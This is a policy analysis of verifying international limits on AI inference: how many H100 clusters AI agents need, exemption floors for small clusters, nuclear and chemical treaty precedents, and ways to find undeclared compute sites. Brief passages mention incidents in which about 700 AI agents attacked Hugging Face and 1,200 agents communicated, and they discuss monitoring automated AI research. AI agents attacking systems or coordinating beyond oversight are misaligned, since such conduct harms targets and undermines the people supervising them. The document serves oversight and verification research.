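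Automated AI research involves far more agents. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the total was probably higher. Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by then, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any part of the research that the company measured.

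### From agents to chips

The same formulas can turn these counts into clusters of 16 H100s, if Kimi K2.6 stands in for the models that the companies really used:

clusters needed = agents at work ÷ agents that one cluster can serve

One cluster can serve about 1,000 agents, each writing 13 tokens a second, if each reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. With histories of 128,000 tokens, the cluster would have enough memory to cache only about 150 of them. Each step would then move about 1,170 gigabytes and take 78 milliseconds, so each agent would still write 13 tokens a second.

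That assumes the agents keep their caches between steps. If the cluster had to process the whole history again for every 1,000 tokens of output, it could serve far fewer agents. In Epoch AI's calculations, the output of the world's Blackwell chips falls fortyfold between the shorter and the longer inputs. The same ratio would leave about 25 agents per cluster.

| Agents | Short contexts (8,000 tokens) | Long contexts (128,000 tokens), caches kept | Long contexts, history processed again |
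|---|---|---|---|
| 700 that attacked Hugging Face | 1 cluster | 5 | 28 |
| 1,200 that communicated | 1 or 2 | 8 | 48 |
| 30,000 on Anthropic's platform | 30 | 200 | 1,200 |

At 26 tokens a second, a cluster serves only 100 agents even with short contexts, so the 30,000 agents would need 300 clusters instead of 30. Newer hardware takes up less room. Epoch AI's totals imply that the same 30,000 agents, at 35 tokens a second each, would need between 3 and 100 Blackwell racks of 72 chips.

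These results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because the companies haven't published the sizes of their models. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much as Moonshot AI for each output token, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot sells at close to cost. On those guesses, each token costs OpenAI almost four times as much to produce. If cost is proportional to the number of chips, a model like GPT-5.5 would need 750 clusters instead of 200.

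On the other hand, agents often wait for a program to finish, and they need no inference while they wait. Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The assumed speed of 13 tokens a second would allow roughly 1,000 tokens per decision, so it is at least plausible.

Even the highest figure is small for a frontier company. Twelve hundred clusters contain 19,200 H100s, or 1.6% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If Claude needs four times as much hardware as Kimi K2.6, the share is about 6%. The same method gives at most 768 H100s for the 1,200 agents in the July incident, or 0.04% of OpenAI's estimated capacity.

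An auditor who measured only the volume of inference would have missed the July incident, because Dean and Larsen hope their audits will be accurate to within about 6%. At the largest sites, a verifier would have to learn what the agents were doing as well as how much computation they used.

### Does automated research need large sites?

Many proposals for monitoring large providers depend on the idea that the worst danger comes from AI systems that rapidly improve AI. If that takes a lot of computing power, a verifier can focus on a few companies. But the AI agents doing this work may not themselves need that much. Two hundred clusters, with 3,200 H100s in total, would cost about $100 million at the 2025 price, which many companies and most governments could afford.

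The case for large sites is stronger if the agents need to test their ideas. An agent can write a new training method in an hour, but testing it may take thousands of chips for days. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025, far more than 30,000 agents would appear to need. If this remains true as agents improve, someone with only 3,200 chips could run the agents but would have few chips left for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that a state with a small hidden stock of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead, which also supports the case for large sites.

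But agents might learn to choose better experiments, or find improvements that they can test on a small scale. Companies know the most about this but publish little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the assessment's main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could increase further.

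The doubling doesn't show how much hardware automated research needs, because Anthropic gained chips and staff over the year as well as better agents. An outsider can't tell from the published version how much each contributed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Existing tests don't measure research automation well enough, and most of the information comes from what companies choose to release.

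Even if the research needs large sites, a general ceiling on inference is a poor way to slow it, because a company could meet the ceiling by turning away customers and keeping its research agents. The pacing plan from Fist and Khan's Institute for Progress (IFP) would do almost the opposite of imposing a ceiling, by moving computing power "towards inference and the development of new AI applications". A rule for this danger would have to limit research use at large sites, and the verifier would need workload records like those Dean and Larsen describe.

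Some of that information could come through ordinary law. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. It would require developers to periodically give the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers would also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. These reports would give a regulator a reason to look at 1,200 agents even if the agents used a negligible share of a company's chips.

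### When modest hardware is enough

For biological assistance and many cyber attacks, the amount of inference that could safely remain would be less than one server can run, so a volume limit would not prevent the danger even if every party obeyed it. Prevention would have to rely mostly on other safeguards.

Companies that keep their weights private can refuse dangerous requests and watch for repeated attempts. This protection ends when somebody publishes a comparable model, because users can remove its safeguards. The remaining defenses are outside the model. In response to Mythos Preview, AISI recommends that organizations install security updates, control access and keep good logs. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption, which would be useful with or without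 an agreement on inference.

A chip limit could still help against the more ambitious versions of these attacks. An attacker with one cluster might be able to break into a few poorly defended companies, while one running the same model on 200 clusters could attack thousands at once and do damage faster than people could repair it. Only the larger attack needs many chips, so the value of a chip limit depends on which attack the parties to an agreement fear more.

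### The same danger on less hardware

The amount of hardware needed for a given capability also falls over time, so a dangerous use that needs a large site now can later run on a small one. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's frontier models quickly. AISI finds that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, although they do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks. It also notes that larger token budgets become affordable as the price per token falls.

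The cost of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 280-fold in two years. Cheaper hardware explains only a factor of about two, and smaller models and better software explain the remaining factor of roughly 140. If the compute needed to run the agents that Anthropic used in August 2026 fell as quickly, a job that takes 200 clusters would fit on one or two by the summer of 2028. This is probably an extreme case, because early chatbots were very inefficient and the compute for long tasks may be harder to reduce than the compute for short answers. Even a tenfold reduction would bring the job down to 20 clusters, or 320 H100s.

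The best models gain more from extra computation than older models do. When AISI raised the budget on its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. So a large site would keep an advantage over a small cluster, even though the small cluster could now do what had once required the large site.

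Whether a limit on large sites stays useful therefore depends on the kind of danger. Instructions for making a pathogen are just as harmful when better models exist elsewhere, so that danger persists once smaller machines can produce them. A cyber attack that works today may fail in a year if defenders have used stronger models to find and repair the flaws it exploits. In automated research, the advantage may go to whoever is furthest ahead, so last year's agents on a small cluster would matter less if the leading companies had better ones. If those companies had agreed to stop advancing, the small cluster would gradually catch up.

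## Exemptions for small clusters and consumer devices

Any limit on inference has to exempt some hardware, because no verifier could visit every home with a gaming computer. Negotiators could exempt hardware by size, so that nobody has to register a cluster below a certain capacity, or by class, so that phones or gaming cards are exempt no matter how many a person owns. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues exempts hardware by size, with a threshold of 16 H100s. American export controls partly exempt it by class.

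### What a size limit measures

A size limit can count arithmetic, memory or the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues at first counted only arithmetic because they thought it mattered more than memory for training, but memory can matter more for inference. A limit of 16 H100e that counted only arithmetic would exempt about 107 of Nvidia's H20s, which do little arithmetic but have fast memory. Together, those H20s would read memory eight times as fast as 16 H100s and could generate far more text. The memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026 closes most of this gap. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only 13 unregistered.

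Memory determines which models fit, but it doesn't show which one the owner is running. Scher and Thiergart point out that a small model working on a very long text may need about as much memory as a large model working on a short one. The limit also probably leaves out the server's ordinary memory, where an owner could keep part of a model.

It is also unclear which kinds of memory count. The new definition refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's post describes the limit as 1,280 gigabytes of "high-bandwidth memory", a type found mostly in data-center chips. Gaming cards and workstations use other types. If all accelerator memory counts, forty gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each would reach the limit exactly, and a forty-first would trigger registration. If only high-bandwidth memory counts, gaming cards are restricted only by the limit on arithmetic, which also allows forty cards if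 each has 40% of an H100's arithmetic.

The two readings give very different results for workstations. If memory counts, three machines with 600 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. If it doesn't, and each machine does 3% as much arithmetic as an H100, an owner could keep more than 500 of them in one building, each able to run its own copy of Kimi K2.6, without registering any.

The limit on connections does little to restrict inference, because replicas of a model barely communicate with each other. But the draft also counts chips that are simply in the same place, and its definition of AI chips includes hardware made for other purposes that can run AI effectively. Read literally, the draft would require an internet café with 41 top gaming cards to register.

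New chips also change what a fixed floor covers. By Nvidia's specifications, a single standard server with eight B200s already exceeds it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 in 2030 and $36,000 in 2035. Very few individuals could exceed the floor today, but by 2035 it would affect many small businesses and some enthusiasts.

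### What a class of device leaves out

A class exemption is easier for the public to follow. Buyers would know when they bought a device whether the rules applied to them, and inspectors would have no reason to enter homes. But the exemption would ignore how many devices someone owned, and devices in the class keep getting more capable. The table compares the two approaches, using the same assumed gaming card and workstation as before.

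| Hardware in one place | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory | Register under the draft's size limit? | Register if consumer devices are exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 0.4 | 32 GB | No | No |
| 41 gaming cards | 16.4 | 1,312 GB | Yes | No |
| One large workstation | 0.03 | 600 GB | No | Depends on whether workstations count as consumer devices |
| Three large workstations | 0.09 | 1,800 GB | Only if this type of memory counts | Same |
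| One H100 | 1 | 80 GB | No | Yes, unless a size limit also applies |

The class is hard to define. According to Scher and Thiergart, American export controls identify advanced AI chips by total performance, by performance density (roughly, performance per unit of chip area), and by whether the maker markets them for data centers. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones. The marketing test helps separate server chips from gaming cards, but it depends partly on how a company chooses to sell its chips. The US government has already had to revise its criteria because chip designs kept changing.

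Leaving out most gaming cards was fairly safe because the controls are mainly meant to stop China from building large AI clusters, for which gaming cards are poorly suited. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could change if people learned to pool gaming cards to train large models, as cryptocurrency miners already do for mining. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice such a pool. Looking for pools would not catch inference on a small model, because it runs on a single card.

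### How many clusters a floor leaves

Epoch AI's higher estimate is that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If 1% of them were in exempt clusters of 16, that would be 160,000 H100e in 10,000 clusters.

How many clusters would have to register depends on how the other 99% is divided among them. Epoch AI's figures on owners and users don't show this, because a company with 100,000 H100e could keep them in one cluster or in a thousand. The total gives only an upper bound on the number of clusters. If the floor were 16 H100e, for instance, fewer than a million clusters could exceed it.

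The table below therefore uses an invented distribution. Clusters above 1,000 H100e hold 95% of the capacity and average 20,000 each. Those between 100 and 1,000 hold 3% and average 300. Those between 16 and 100 hold 1% and average 40, and the last 1% is in clusters of exactly 16.

| Floor (H100e) | Upper bound on registered clusters | Registered clusters in the example | Exempt capacity in the example | Exempt clusters needed to reach 50,000 H100e |
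|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 760 | 800,000 H100e | 50 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 2,360 | 320,000 H100e | 500 |
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 6,360 | 160,000 H100e | 3,125 |

With a floor of 1,000, the verifier in this example would monitor about as many sites as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covers more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Lowering the floor to 16 would add 5,600 clusters, giving the verifier more than eight times as many sites, but those clusters would contain only 4% of the world's capacity.

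The last column shows why a verifier might want to cover them anyway. It gives the number of exempt clusters needed for the forbidden operation in the earlier example, which took 50,000 H100e. One organization could plausibly run 50 clusters in secret. Running 3,125 would be much harder and would take nearly a third of all the exempt clusters in the example.

### Why the draft says sixteen

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips partly because inspectors would struggle to enforce a lower one. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. That threshold is already well below the size they are confident governments can locate, but they say it may have to fall to 8.

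They also argue that 16 is low enough, because a cluster of that size would train models very slowly and the draft would ban the research that could make such a cluster more useful.

Some critics want a higher floor, such as 64 H100s. They reason that if the largest training runs of 2025 caused no catastrophe, a somewhat larger exempt cluster would be safe too. Those runs took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years at half their rated 8-bit speed. Most of the disagreement comes from the draft's training limit, which is 500 times lower than the computation used in those runs. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months, while 16 would take two years. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the computation used to train models such as DeepSeek-V3. They left this margin because better methods will make models trained with the same amount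 of computation more capable.

In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart considered floors of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100e but concluded that the available information wasn't enough to choose between them. They thought a verifier might exclude data centers with only a few AI chips, once inspectors had confirmed the owners' reports. But they expected evaders to divide training among medium-sized sites, which a state could easily afford even if it raised the cost by 30%. They thought the verifier might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers in favorable conditions, but would more likely have to cover many more over time.

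For inference, the choice of floor depends more on which models exempt clusters should be unable to run. Sixteen H100s can't hold Kimi K3, but 64 could hold three copies. Even if the floor were lowered to eight H100s, their 640 gigabytes of memory could still hold Kimi K2.6. Excluding that model would require a floor of about six H100s, and even then an owner could compress the model further. No floor of this kind would affect models that fit on a gaming card.

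### Reporting and inspection under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one threshold for reporting and a higher one for inspection. Schedule 2 chemicals can contribute to weapons but also have some commercial uses. In guidance from Britain's national authority (UKNA, 2025), their reporting threshold is one-tenth of the threshold for international inspection. Inspectors therefore learn about a plant well before it is large enough to inspect.

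An agreement on inference could do the same by requiring reports for clusters above 16 H100e but inspections only for those above 160. In the invented distribution, owners would report 6,360 clusters, and inspectors would be responsible for fewer than 2,360 of them. The verifier would have a much more complete list of owners for little extra work, but would have to take many of their reports on trust.

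The chemical rules also exempt some diluted mixtures. American regulations used to count a Schedule 2 chemical in a mixture only if it made up at least 30%. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered this threshold for one group of these chemicals, Schedule 2A, to bring its rules closer to international guidelines. A dilute mixture is less worrying because someone making a weapon would usually have to extract the chemical first, which takes equipment and time.

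Scattering chips over many sites is a kind of dilution that hampers training but hardly affects inference, because replicas work independently.

### The nuclear exemptions

The IAEA's exemption applies to a whole country rather than to each site. Its model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), lets a state exempt up to one kilogram in total of "special fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts according to its enrichment, e, the fraction made up of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction:

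counted weight = weight × e, if e is at least 20%

counted weight = weight × 5 × e², if e is below 20%

Five kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment or 125 kilograms at 4% would use up the allowance. The formula gives less weight to material that is further from being usable in a weapon.

This allowance is small compared with what a bomb requires. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out making a nuclear explosive (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, eight times a state's allowance. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, which leaves a smaller margin.

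A state can exempt 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is a full significant quantity, and the inspection system doesn't cover mining or ore processing. This omission is tolerable because natural uranium must go through further stages, such as enrichment or irradiation in a reactor, before it can be used in a bomb, and the IAEA inspects those stages. An exempt chip, by contrast, can run a downloaded model without passing through any monitored stage.

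A national allowance would be more useful for inference. The draft limits the size of each exempt cluster but not the national total, although it forbids parties from spreading chips across too many places to monitor. An agreement could also limit each country to 25,000 exempt H100e, half of what the forbidden operation in the earlier example needs. A country could then have at most 1,562 exempt clusters of 16 H100e.

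The verifier could check this allowance from a running balance of chips, without visiting the exempt clusters, if the records were accurate enough. They may not be, since even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is twelve times the allowance.

### When nobody can check the exemption

The IAEA learned from its small quantities protocol that an exemption can remove the means of checking it. From 1974, a state could sign this protocol if its nuclear material was below the exemption limits and none of it was in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the state's reporting duties and all inspections. According to VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, it suspended even the initial report on the state's material, so the IAEA couldn't verify that the state qualified.

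The IAEA's governing board recognized this as a weakness in 2005. The revised rules, in *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006), require an initial report and allow inspections. A state also loses the exemption as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, before any material arrives there.

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues wouldn't require owners below the floor to report anything either, but governments would have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The treaty also forbids owners from combining exempt chips into a larger cluster or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring. It wouldn't require every chip to be registered, because Scher and colleagues expect few to be missing once the larger clusters are registered.

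That may be reasonable for training, which would take thousands of missing chips, but a dozen could run inference on a capable model. A verifier would learn from an initial report modeled on the IAEA's 2005 reform who owned such chips, but not what they were running.

### Changing the floor

Nuclear thresholds have changed slowly. The small quantities protocol was in place for 31 years before it was reformed, and the main uranium values for a significant quantity date from 1980. Moore explains that lowering the plutonium value from 8 to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so any such change is politically difficult.

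An AI floor would have to change much faster. By the earlier calculation, it would have to fall to 0.6 H100e within three years to keep the same control over training. Because hardware is also getting cheaper, the most someone could spend on unregistered hardware would fall from $500,000 to about $8,400, the price of a high-end workstation. A floor that low would cover the ordinary computer owners whom the draft was meant to exempt.

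The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the floor immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The change would then lapse unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. An owner with 12 H100s might therefore have to register them and start moving them to a monitored site, even though the requirement could lapse a month later.

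Starting with the largest clusters would let treaty parties lower the size floor as inspectors get better at finding small sites, but Scher and colleagues warn that it would also give states more time to hide chips. They cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for adapting an agreement to what parties can detect. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union then moved their testing underground and continued it for decades.

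## Finding inference sites that have not been declared

Lowering the registration floor achieves little if owners can ignore it and inspectors can't find their sites. An undeclared site still leaves traces, because its chips use electricity, give off heat, cost money and need people to install them. Most of these traces become harder to detect as the site gets smaller, some much faster than others.

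*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch violations. A state could use five of them without the suspect's cooperation: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others need access for inspectors, and two need special chips. The list comes from the literature and informal interviews, and the paper doesn't test any of the methods.

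Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think whistleblower programs, staff interviews or national intelligence could each verify an agreement alone if states fully developed them, but say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements.

### How much electricity a site uses

Nvidia rates its standard server of eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The table scales this up to three sizes of site, using MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip and an assumed yearly average of about 1.2 kilowatts for an American home. Cooling would add to each site's power use.

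| Site | Servers | Power | Cost of the chips | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server group of 16 chips | 2 | 20 kilowatts | $500,000 | 17 |
| Room of 1,000 chips | 125 | 1.3 megawatts | $31 million | 1,060 |
| Campus of 100,000 chips | 12,500 | 128 megawatts | $3.1 billion | 106,000 |

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska data center had 199,000 H100e in September 2026 and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. By late 2028, Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A method that can't detect sites below 10 megawatts would miss a site with up to about 8,400 H100e at the 2026 rate, or 23,000 at the 2028 rate.

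### Satellite and thermal imagery

Analysts recognize a data center from above mainly by its cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers. This is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

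The paper's measured evidence comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that its 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

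Larger sites also need substations and power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that serve aluminum smelters, which use about as much power as the largest data centers. They think it unlikely that any large data center currently relies on buried lines, but this judgment isn't based on a survey.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mostly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Satellite images taken over months can show such a site being built, but a smaller one may move into an existing building, with no construction to see. Searching widely is also expensive. At about $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price in the study, one set of images of the whole United States would cost roughly $150 million.

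Epoch AI admits that some data centers are too obscure for its mapping project to find. It warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to hide. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt hall that was due to have opened. The cooling units were installed but cold, so the company concluded that the hall wasn't running yet. Thermal images can therefore show whether a large building is in use, but in this case the company already knew where to look.

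### Electricity records and network traffic

Data centers use a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

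*How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A room of 1,000 chips would therefore be hard to pick out even among known data centers, and its load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The United States alone has millions of ordinary electricity customers that use about 0.1 megawatts, which is five times as much as a group of 16 chips.

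Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a site that generates its own power won't appear in a utility's records, and large covert generators may be feasible. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for a campus of 100,000 H100s.

Undeclared sites are even harder to find from their network traffic. The 16-chip cluster described earlier produces at most about 19,000 output tokens a second. With eight input tokens for each output token and four bytes per token, it would send and receive a total of about 5.5 megabits a second, similar to one high-definition video stream. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need about 34 gigabits a second, which commercial fiber lines can carry.

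Who connects to a site may be more informative than how much data passes through it. A public service needs many users, who must have some way to find and reach it. An operator running agents for itself, however, may have no outside users.

### Sales, customs and bank records

Finding chips through purchase records depends much less on the size of the building that houses them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has located the data centers that house about 15% of the world's AI chips but has traced 78% of the chips to the companies that own them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Epoch AI searched only for the largest sites. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which searched public data for clusters of many sizes, estimated that it had captured only 10–20% of those that existed.

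Public procurement records can reveal the purchase of a single server. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and reports that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. These buyers had published their purchases, but a government that planned to cheat on an agreement would probably stop doing so.

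Chip smuggling is a better test, because smugglers try to stay hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected evidence from indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100e had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, so the documented cases would cover about 45%. If the total were 1.6 million, the top of its range, they would cover 19%. Even the documented cases don't necessarily show where the chips are now running.

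Black-market sellers also sell chips in quantities far above the draft treaty's registration threshold. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese websites. Server sellers who reported their stock had about 1,200 chips on average, enough for 75 groups of 16. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs and bank records work best for large flows. The gap of more than $3 billion between Malaysian and Chinese trade records is enough to buy about 100,000 H100s, but a $500,000 purchase could easily pass as ordinary business equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking for imports far above what a region's declared sites need, and asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. As a precedent, they cite a bank's report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led the authorities to seize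 over $100 million, but they offer no comparable case involving AI chips.

If a register covered every new chip from the factory onward, the verifier would only have to search for chips sold before it began. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This figure is also a judgment, since nobody has done the tracing. The paper concludes that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but it can't rule out a hidden one.

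### Informants and inspectors

An operator that wants to hide about 1,000 chips could put them in one room that uses 1.3 megawatts, or spread them across 62 sites, each with 16 chips and using 20 kilowatts. Spreading them out makes imagery and electricity records nearly useless for finding them, but the operator still has to buy about 124 servers. It also needs 62 premises with power and internet connections, and probably more people to set them up.

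If each person who knows about the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 10% with ten people at a single site. It rises to 71% with two people at each of the 62 sites, and to 99% with 500 people at a campus.

The 1% figure is invented, and the people may not act independently. Baker and colleagues stress that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and a government would choose loyal ones. A small team could also manage all 62 sites remotely without telling landlords or electricians what the machines were for. That would remove most of the advantage of having more potential informants, although someone would still have to make the purchases. A whistleblower's report might also expose only one of the 62 sites.

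Governments can encourage reporting by paying for it. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program that gives people who report securities violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The researchers also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a hostile government might stop its employees from contacting a verifier.

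Inspectors inside a building could recognize two servers as easily as 2,000, so the main difficulty with inspections is knowing where to go. Inspectors also need the state's permission to enter. Most of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* reviews therefore include challenge inspections, in which a verifier can demand to visit a suspicious undeclared site.

### One owner with a downloaded model

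None of this would help much against a person who already owns a suitable workstation and runs a downloaded model alone. They have no colleagues to report them, serve no customers and buy nothing new. The model doesn't need an internet connection after the download. Even a server with eight H100s uses only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, though it would be noisy and need special wiring.

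A verifier could find this owner through an old sales record, if one exists, or through someone the owner told. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer processors from its analysis, and Baker and colleagues consider only uses that involve thousands of chips. Neither describes a way to find such an owner, and it is hard to think of one that wouldn't involve monitoring private computers.

### Combining weak evidence

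For larger sites, a verifier could combine several kinds of evidence, each serving as a separate test. In a hypothetical country with a million commercial buildings, 100 buildings each contain an undeclared room of 1,000 chips. Each test flags 90% of the buildings with hidden rooms and 1% of the other buildings, and the tests are independent.

| Tests that flag the building | Hidden rooms | Innocent buildings |
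|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Two | 81 | 100 |
| Three | 73 | 1 |

With a single test, inspectors would visit about 111 buildings that had no hidden room for every hidden room they found. If each visit cost $20,000 (also an invented figure), checking every flagged building would cost about $200 million. With three tests, the cost would fall to about $1.5 million, but inspectors would miss 27 hidden rooms.

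Real tests are unlikely to be this good or this independent. *How to Catch a GPU* treats imagery and power use as independent, but a hospital has both large chillers and a steady electrical load, so both tests could wrongly flag it. Purchase records are more likely to add independent evidence, because few hospitals buy 125 AI servers.

A verifier might therefore start with chips missing from sales records, then check the electricity use of addresses connected to the buyer, and request an inspection if an informant or a satellite image supported the suspicion. For a group of 16 chips, imagery and power use would add almost nothing, so the verifier would have to rely on the purchase record and the informant.

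False alarms also cause political problems. Inspectors who visit a factory or military base that has no undeclared inference may learn secrets unrelated to AI, and the state may be less willing to admit them next time.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have disagreed before about how many such visits to allow. In early 1963, Mark Daley writes in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections could provide more assurance, but they were also an opportunity to spy. Daley emphasizes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a complete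 ban and settled that year for the partial one described earlier.

In the invented country, two tests leave the verifier with 181 suspicious buildings, 81 of which contain hidden rooms. If a quota like this let it inspect three of them at random, it would have an 83% chance of finding at least one hidden room, and seven inspections would raise that to 99%. But if the country had only one hidden room, three inspections would find it about 2% of the time and seven about 6%. Three inspections might therefore be enough for a government worried about a large hidden program, but even seven would do little to reassure one worried about a single site.

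Better detection technology might not make agreement easier. Daley argues that software that uses power, hiring and supply data to find a hidden cluster can also reveal how quickly a rival could mobilize its computing power, or where its weak points are. A state might then refuse to share the data. He wants verification systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can work against a determined state.

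Daley draws on a comparison between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Using the example of an agreement about large training runs, he places large AI clusters between the two, because outsiders can see the buildings but can't easily tell what the chips are doing. A small inference site is closer to the fermenter, because it is hard to find and its equipment has many legitimate uses.

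## Inference hosted abroad and reached over the internet

Inspectors need a state's permission to enter a building, and the servers that process a request may be in a state that has not joined any agreement. If companies moved their inference to such a state, the total run inside the participating states would fall while their citizens used as much inference as before. Negotiators would therefore have to decide which country each request counts toward, and what participating states can do about host states that don't join.

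### Five countries, one request

Suppose a shop in Brazil uses an AI assistant from a French company. The French company runs an open-weight model from a Chinese developer on chips it rents from a Japanese cloud company, in a data center in Malaysia. Each government could obtain different evidence about the shop's requests.

| Connection to the request | Country | Evidence its government could most easily obtain |
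|---|---|---|
| User | Brazil | The shop's payments to the provider |
| Provider | France | Numbers of requests, tokens and customers |
| Data center | Malaysia | Chip imports, electricity use and the building itself |
| Chip owner | Japan | How many chips the company owns and who rents them |
| Model developer | China | Almost nothing, because anyone can download the weights |

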